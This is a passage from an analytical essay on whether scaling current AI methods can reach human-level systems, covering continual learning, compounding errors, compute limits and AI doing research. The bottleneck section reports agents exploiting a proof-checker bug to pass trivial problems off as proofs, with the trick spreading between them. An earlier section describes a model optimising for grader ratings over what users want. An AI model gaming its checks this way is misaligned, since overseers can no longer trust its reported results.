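Amodei's best example was programming. A new engineer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it at the start of the task. He said that complaints about Claude's programming were rarely about its lack of experience at the company. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written memory of the work, and few other jobs leave one. Amodei thought Patel had conceded the main point, that a model can learn what it needs from text wherever the text exists.

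The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of a job anyone could write down. Amodei expected a future system to study Patel's past edits, read what viewers said about them, and ask him and his staff questions. That would turn some unspoken knowledge into text. But the editors probably couldn't explain everything they know, and a model would have to infer the rest from examples and corrections.

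The length of the record is another difficulty. An editor who takes in 50,000 words a day passes a million words in four weeks and six million in six months, not counting video. Patel said the usual input limit had grown from about 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years. He also said people noticed models getting worse when the input was very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. The chips have to store intermediate results for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory, and a model trained on short inputs will do badly on long ones. Patel pointed out that training on longer inputs also leaves fewer examples for the same compute.

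If Amodei is right, scaling up an existing technique would make up for much of a missing ability. He also said Anthropic was working on continual learning itself and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two, which shows less confidence in scaling. Oriol Vinyals of Google still lists learning from experience among what current models lack.

The ARC-AGI-3 results have since strengthened Amodei's half of the argument. A model that kept its earlier reasoning learned unfamiliar games faster than the typical person who finished them, with no change to its weights. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's best-paper prize for work that gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code. That history can grow far beyond what fits in the model's input. But a game ends after a few levels, and neither result shows whether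 a system gets better at a job over several months. A fair test would give the same model a year of one person's work, correct it as an employer would, and compare its last month with its first. It should also include a copy with the same notes but none of the corrections, because otherwise a general upgrade or better instructions could be mistaken for learning.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

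Amodei's own doubt is about work whose results nobody can quickly check. He expected skills to keep carrying over to such work, but he could imagine models doing everything checkable and transferring much of that skill to other work, yet not enough to do all of it.

Patel thought the emphasis on checking suggested that models do not really generalise. If they did, he would not expect their progress to differ so much between work that is easy to check and work that is not, since people's abilities do not divide so neatly between mathematics and judging a plan. He added that even a software engineer's job can include work that is hard to check, such as writing long memos about a grand vision. Amodei answered that such memos are more a part of running a company than of software engineering, though he granted that engineers do write design documents.

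The newest models show signs of such a split. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what its user wants. He thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from what the user had in mind. This is one commentator's opinion, based on his own and other users' impressions, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said only that the company had more work to do to make the models nice to work with. Tests of research judgement point to a similar weakness. If training rewards whatever a grader can measure, one might expect this weakness, and more of the same training could widen the gap.

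ARC Prize plans to address part of this problem in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. Faisal says the test will require models to create new ideas. Its designers will need a way to recognise good ideas reliably, thousands of times over. As soon as somebody works out how to do this, developers could use the same method in training to reward models for inventiveness.

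## Arguments that scaling must fall short

A test like ARC-AGI shows what current systems cannot do, but the next model may be able to do it. Some critics have therefore looked for arguments that would hold for any future model. One is that learning from data how to behave like a person is mathematically infeasible, and another is that small errors must eventually ruin any long piece of work. A more practical argument is that scaling works, but developers will run short of text, chips, electricity or money before they have scaled far enough.

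### Learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt at a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They give Dr. Ingenia data with no errors or bias and any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist and Dr. Ingenia only has to find it.

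Each piece of data pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. From such pairs Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ is the set that would be human-like in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The length of the description a situation needs is n, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better.

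The paper concludes that even this modest task is intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow explosively with n. If the number of steps doubled with each extra bit in the description of a situation, a thousand times as much compute would only cover situations with descriptions ten bits longer, and scaling would be hopeless. On this view, any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of other situations.

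The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Earlier work by Hirahara had shown that telling these cases apart is intractable, on the usual assumption that the problems called NP-hard have no fast general solution. The argument then runs as follows:

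1. Suppose a fast learning method M could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the labelled strings from the puzzle, as if they were situations and human behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings.
4. If it beats chance, a short program that predicts the labels must exist. If it fails after many tries, there is almost certainly none.

M would then solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so M cannot exist.

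The dispute is about step 2. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the assumption was that M could learn from human behaviour, but the puzzle's strings can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method that is useless on the output of an encryption program may still learn to predict chess players' moves. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit, such as the rules of a game.

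Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would apply to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks learned to classify years ago. It would even apply to the trivial task of deciding whether a picture is darker than a certain average brightness. So either the proof or its translation of the question into mathematics must be flawed.

The original paper's appendix requires the learning method M to work whatever the distribution of the data. With this requirement the theorem holds, but it proves only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. To extend this result to human-like AI, someone would have to show that human behaviour is among the unlearnable patterns.

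One argument is that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so their behaviour contains patterns as hard to learn as any in the puzzle. Guerzhoy answers that people often need pen and paper for this. If the data include the written steps, learning may become easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could predict the result, but neither could a human colleague without the key, so an employer would be unlikely to count this as a missing ability.

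The performance of existing models is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which sets a very low bar. By Hoffmann's formula, Chinchilla typically gave the right next token a probability of about 14%, while random guessing among tens of thousands of tokens would give it less than 0.01%. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that small cases may be easy and that the difficulty arises as situations grow more complicated. But language models generally predict text better when they have more of the preceding text.

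Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof, though he does not claim to have shown that a machine can learn human thinking from data. Even a sound version of the theorem would not favour research into new methods over scaling. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, so the result would rule out a new architecture trained on human behaviour as well as a bigger transformer.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes a different argument from principle, that AGI is impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. It stresses that human thinking has to cope with open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments, where, roughly, the past is not a reliable sample of the future. It also attributes rising test scores partly to contaminated training data and badly built tests. That is a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but it cannot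 explain the mathematical proofs of 2026, because there were no published answers for the models to memorise. A system also does not need an exact model of a person to replace that person's work. People manage in unpredictable environments without exact models, so anyone making this argument has to explain what people have that lets them succeed and that a machine could not have.

### Errors that compound

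Yann LeCun's best-known objection to language models concerns the way they write, one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right and a 1,000-token answer has almost no chance. Scaling can lower the error rate, but unless it falls to zero, long enough answers will still fail.

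The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. If errors cluster, the same average error rate spoils far fewer answers. For example, a model that gets 1% of its tokens wrong could make all its mistakes in one answer out of ten.

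Recovery matters even more. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a two-state model, in which a system is either on course or off course. At each token, the system goes off course with probability e if it is on course, and gets back with probability r if it is off course. In the long run, the system is on course for a fraction r / (e + r) of the time, however long the answer. The last column of this table assumes a 10% chance of recovery at each token.

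| Tokens | 1% errors, no recovery | 0.1% errors, no recovery | 1% errors, 10% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 0.005% | 91% |

At 1,000 tokens, a modest ability to recover from errors helps far more than a tenfold cut in errors. A model can gain this ability from training, since reinforcement learning rewards it for detecting a mistake, or from outside software. A Lean proof checker, for instance, can reject a bad step and make the model try again.

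The record of current systems much better fits the view that models can recover from errors. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that language models routinely write coherent text thousands of tokens long and can correct themselves along the way. Claude's August work on the Riemann hypothesis, a more extreme case, took about 31 million tokens. Under LeCun's formula, it would have had an even chance of success only if fatal errors came less than once in 44 million tokens. Some 650 ideas failed during the work, but the final result was still correct.

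However, LeCun's formula gives the chance that every token is right, while the recovery model gives the chance that the system is on course at the end. A mathematician cares only about the final proof, but an agent that deletes the wrong files or sends a customer the wrong contract cannot undo the mistake by reasoning further.

Recovery also requires detecting the mistake. If r were 0.1% instead of 10%, with the same 1% error rate, the system would be on course only 9% of the time. A model can often test a computer program, but it may have no reliable way to tell that a business plan went wrong at the second step. LeCun's argument is therefore partly right. Language models don't have to collapse over long outputs, but they will be less dependable where neither they nor their software can detect an error. The difficulty of checking outputs already limits reinforcement learning.

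### Text and its substitutes

Developers could also run out of text to train on. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, projects that models in 2031 may have 200 to 400 times the compute of those now in use, and that text will be in short supply well before then. On Hoffmann's formula, a company with 300 times as much compute should train on about 17 times as much text. For a model like the largest K2-Horizon, that would mean some 260 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and part of K2-Horizon's text was already synthetic.

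Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They think this "data wall" may slow progress without stopping it, because developers can use compute to produce more data. Repeatedly training a model on its own writing can make it worse. But a model that reasons for a long time or searches through many attempts can produce better answers than it would give immediately, and the next model can train on those answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in much this way. Its network guided a search that found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then learned to suggest those moves directly.

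Simulations and reinforcement-learning tasks are another substitute. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge set of software-generated tasks, so the supply depended on compute rather than human authors. This suits games, code and mathematics, where a program can produce a problem and score the answer. It is less clear how to generate a million realistic negotiations or editorial decisions. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning supplies little information per unit of compute, which suggests that this substitute will require a lot of compute.

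The shortage of text is therefore a strong argument against relying on larger pretrained models alone, but a weaker one against scaling in general, because more compute can mostly make up for the missing data.

### Chips, electricity and money

Compute is also limited. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months. If both trends lasted from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 39-fold and the largest data centre about 115-fold. A training run of the same length could then use roughly 100 times as much compute, about the increase that used to separate one numbered GPT generation from the next.

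The leading developers have been growing faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. They can grow this fast because they started with a small share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025. If three companies held a quarter of the total and expanded 4-fold a year while the total expanded 2.5-fold, they would need all of it within three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also concludes that within a few years, these companies may be able to grow only about as fast as world production.

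Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for a site of that size, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Meta's much larger Hyperion site will probably take four to five years. A company that plans this far ahead has to commit the money before it knows whether the previous increase in scale was worth it.

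Memory is scarce too. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processors in AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. In very large training runs, moving data between chips can take longer than the calculation itself, so each additional chip contributes less. Better designs can relieve some of these constraints. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

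In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency's earlier report projected 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3% of world demand. The difficulty is getting enough electricity to particular places, rather than a global shortage. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and the IEA says some will never be built. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the renewable power plants they serve, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Some developers are installing gas turbines on site, but turbines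 are also in short supply.

The IEA also expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow almost 100-fold over those five years. Chips would then have to do about 33 times as much calculation per unit of electricity, which means doubling their efficiency every year. By comparison, hardware improvements have raised compute per dollar by about 1.5-fold a year. Either chip efficiency will improve unusually quickly, or the growth of compute will slow, or the IEA's projection is too low.

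Money is probably the firmest limit on how fast AI can scale. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew 2.5-fold a year for another four years, it would reach $39 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States. The IEA expects far less, about $4 trillion of additional investment related to data centres by 2030. It also says that technology companies can no longer fund this investment alone, so construction now depends on whether lenders and shareholders expect AI to be profitable.

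Together, these limits make it unlikely that compute can keep growing much longer at the rate of the past decade, though none of them would stop scaling by 2030. That could change if AI starts to generate enough revenue to pay for the expansion.

### Bottlenecks that more compute may not remove

*From AGI to ASI* is mostly about what would come after human-level AI (AGI). Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They discuss four routes from AGI to ASI, several of which developers could follow at once: more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. The seven possible bottlenecks they list are also relevant before AGI.

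| Possible bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good data run out | Synthetic data, simulation, methods that need less data |
| Money, chips and energy cannot keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
| Neural networks trained in today's way cannot reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as the easy ideas run out | Automated researchers |
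| Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Nobody can score very capable systems reliably | Tests that AI helps to create and mark |
| Governments or the public slow development down | Economic and military competition |

Genewein and colleagues do not think pretraining alone can reach AGI, however far developers scale it. They report fairly broad agreement that adding reinforcement learning and long reasoning is not enough either. The resulting systems still lack continual learning, much longer memory and dependable decision-making. But Genewein and colleagues call these further additions "evolutions" of the present approach, and think it may develop into AGI fairly smoothly as researchers add components. They therefore reject the strong reading and hold a view close to the middle one.

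One objection to scaling is that today's models may seem inventive only because people have already supplied the concepts they use. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern model could do if it were trained on just as much text, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would have neither calculus nor the concept of universal gravitation.

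The comparison is a little unfair to the model. No single person living before Newton could have reached relativity either, which took generations of people with telescopes, clocks and laboratories. A fairer test would give many copies of such a model instruments and a few centuries to work, and nobody knows whether they would ever invent calculus. The proofs of 2026 show that models can combine existing mathematical ideas in ways that experts had missed, which is impressive but doesn't settle whether they can create ideas as new as calculus was.

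The scoring problem is easier to observe. Genewein and colleagues describe a study that asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, although some agents protested and tried to warn the organisers. More compute would have produced more false proofs. When a score only roughly measures what people want, a stronger search can find flaws in the score before it finds good work.

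### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to calculate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower growth therefore reduces progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model makes one growth rate proportional to the other:

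growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

The constant c comes from the historical record. If the horizon now doubles every 7 months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every 14 months.

One projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. On that path, AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033, not in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

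As a partial check, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models within each family were trained in nearly the same way. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off among the largest models, but two families are not much evidence for a rule that has to hold for a decade.

Progress has already outpaced the forecast. In METR's latest figures, the horizon is up to 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in the autumn of 2027, before the expected slowdown begins. METR also found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly proportional rule. METR suspected that AI's contribution to research was the cause. Whitfill and colleagues had deliberately left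 out that contribution by assuming that only compute limits the discovery of better methods.

On the strong reading, a slowdown in compute growth mainly delays a system that matches people. If the present method needed 1,000 times as much compute as today, developers would reach that amount in five years if compute grew fourfold each year, and in ten if it doubled each year. But if a lack of money or electricity stopped growth at 100 times today's compute, the strong reading could be true in principle and developers would still never build such a system.

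On the middle reading, the outcome depends on how closely research is tied to compute. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and better methods multiply that by 3, so effective compute grows 12-fold. If compute growth falls to 2-fold and methods keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows 6-fold a year. If research slows in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, it grows only about 3.5-fold. Scale-dependent methods make the second case more likely, because their advantage stops widening when training runs stop growing.

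On the weak reading, timing matters most. If systems become good researchers before the slowdown, existing chips could run a great many of them. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and Genewein and colleagues observe that a company could multiply its automated researchers by that factor within weeks, or even hours, by moving chips from other work. But the same chips would still have to run the experiments, so discoveries would not increase by the same factor. If the slowdown comes first, people will have to find the missing methods with less new compute. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to look harder for new paradigms if scaling reaches a ceiling.

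## Observations of AI doing research and paid work

On the weak reading, the most important fact about current systems is how well they do AI research. Their developers now use them for this every day and publish some figures on the results. The figures describe real work, but the companies choose what to measure and usually have AI measure it. For other occupations, the best evidence comes from paid projects and employment statistics.

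### Research inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, OpenAI reported a rise from 13% to 35%.

When OpenAI first published success rates, in September, it said an AI agent had classified each task as a success or a failure. The company grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and excluded those with unclear outcomes. It revised the method for November. Excluding unclear outcomes may inflate the success rate, because research often ends without a clear result. Staff also choose which tasks to delegate. If they have learned what agents are good at, the success rate would rise even with the same model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad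 de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes of this kind. If staff now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

Success varied widely by type of task. The table combines OpenAI's examples with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

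| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Developers need practice environments to extend reinforcement learning to new kinds of work, so the low figure for environments is evidence that people still do much of the labour behind scaling.

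METR's time-horizon curve, fitted to just the two October success rates, gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about two hours and 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% figure at a similar 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that projections from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times these figures. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer. An expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of that time, so the same task could count as much shorter at OpenAI. Even so, if agents fail one in five 15-minute tasks, the length of the work cannot be the main problem. They may have misunderstood the request or lacked knowledge that everyone on the team shares.

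Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3 and none had reached AL5.

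Anthropic's own models did the rating from Slack messages and other internal records, so they could easily miss a decision that two people made over lunch. A share of the work also doesn't show which parts mattered most.

OpenAI asked some of its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra followed two months later, and its pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, though one employee had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

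### Whether progress has sped up

Agents can do a large share of the work without speeding up progress much if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits it. At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work every day. The company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, and much of the extra agent time is too recent to have affected a finished model.

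Anthropic's acceleration looks much larger. METR estimates the pace at 1.9 times what it was earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

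A productivity gain like this is hard to convert into a pace of progress. Anthropic earlier estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times what it then observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of people's work would be enough. The newer figures, a 12-fold productivity gain and a 1.9-fold pace of progress, fall between the two views. But people who enjoy a tool may overrate it, and some of their output with it may be work they would otherwise have skipped. The 1.9-fold figure is also an average over a year in which the tools kept improving.

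Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on experiments and staff, so the two findings may be compatible.

Readers of METR's report have drawn different lessons from it. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, may be less than a year away. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell how much. He noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's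 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of automated AI research in general depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### Research judgement

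People at both companies still decide which problems to work on and which results to trust. Two tests with similar names measure how well models could take over parts of this work, and their results suggest opposite conclusions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for a given problem. Its eight tasks in AI development are secret, but a published sample task asks for the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion. The pool covers nine languages, ranging from Mandarin, with 1.5 billion tokens, to Zulu, with 12 million. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result. The model then designs another experiment, and this repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing. The agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so no model can score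 higher by being better at coding.

Jaffe and Sherburn also paid 24 experts to attempt the tasks through the same coding agent, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours ÷ model's hours

If an expert needs 40 hours for a task and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

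The models' best results after the full 40 hours, measured relative to the expert's result, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has grown more slowly.

They also succeeded without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the official entries with the published literature, and none contained a new component. The better entries mostly combined known techniques, and a few altered one. The experts invented nothing either. Of their entries, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% altered a technique. Relying on known techniques is probably sensible with 40 hours on one chip.

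Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

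TasteVal doesn't test the choice of research problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of these pairs, while the team estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%.

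Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of runs, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, which found two near chance and one below it.

The comparison somewhat favours the people. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could revise their scores after talking to a colleague, but the models could not. In the larger set that the 92 pairs came from, researchers agreed only 53% of the time before talking to a colleague. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and cannot show who was right, whereas TasteVal scored what actually happened.

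These differences may explain why a model can do so well on one test and so badly on the other. In TasteVal, the model gets feedback after every experiment and can recover from a poor first guess, while in TASTE it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. TASTE is closer to the decision a company faces when it commits half its chips to one training run.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found a similar weakness in management research, where eleven leading models barely beat chance at judging research pitches. Language models fine-tuned (given a short run of further training) on journals' publication decisions showed better judgement than both the leading models and human experts. They may partly have learned what editors like, which isn't always what is true or important. Still, the result suggests that models that seem to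 lack this ability might need only suitable training data, rather than a much larger size or a new design.

### Whether AI could find the missing methods

The weak reading depends on the argument that scaled AI systems could find a method for continual learning themselves. They can already write code and run experiments, and training on checkable tasks keeps improving both skills. A new learning method is partly checkable, because someone can train a model with it and measure what the model learns. Once AI systems can carry out the whole research cycle, a company can run thousands of them at once. If people could eventually find a method for continual learning, then enough automated researchers should find one too, perhaps sooner. Scaling would then have led to a successor that learns lastingly from experience, even if the strong reading is false because the present design never does so at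 any size.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites progress on CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is far easier than thinking of one, but researchers must be able to do it before they can build on other people's work.

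The argument also works if AI researchers aren't brilliant. If people spent 5% of their research time choosing directions and AI took over the other 95%, each person could direct 20 times as much research. However, someone has to check what the agents produce. Agents' work at OpenAI can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If checking took another 15% of the original time, each person could direct only 5 times as much research, and a shortage of chips for experiments could reduce that further.

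Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, answers the most ambitious version of the argument, in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues that ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

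Cunningham and colleagues expressed the same condition using Epoch AI's index of general ability. As Jaffe and Sherburn summarise it, progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the index multiplies effective research effort by at least about 1.17 (e^0.154). Cunningham and colleagues estimated a multiplier of about 1.09 (e^0.09) from reports of how much AI helps researchers. Over ten points, research effort would therefore grow about 2.5-fold, short of the 4.7-fold growth needed.

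In these terms the loop is too weak by a factor of 1.7, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's. The findings in TasteVal might close this gap. Better-designed experiments get more out of the same chips, and when Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the calculation, progress sustained itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. But the result assumes that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of research spending. The calculation also assumes that skill at designing experiments improves as fast on thousands of chips as it did on eight small tasks.

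Even if Naam is right, the weak reading could still be true, because finding the missing methods doesn't require an explosion. Automated researchers that only maintained the current pace of progress might, within a few years, find a way for AI systems to learn from experience.

The lack of invention in TasteVal is a more direct difficulty, since critics of scaling expect the missing abilities to need new ideas. But TasteVal's standard for invention is strict. OpenAI's training of GPT-3 with human feedback changed what language models could be used for, yet TasteVal might well have classed it as a combination or alteration of known techniques because it adapted an existing method. If continual learning needs a similar step, current systems may be closer to finding it than the lack of inventions suggests. But neither TasteVal nor the companies' reports offer much evidence that AI can come up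 with an idea that has no close precedent, if continual learning needs one.

### Paid work outside AI companies

AI research suits AI unusually well because nearly all of it happens on a computer and the people delegating the work understand how the models tend to behave. Other paid work is a harder test of whether the same abilities carry over.

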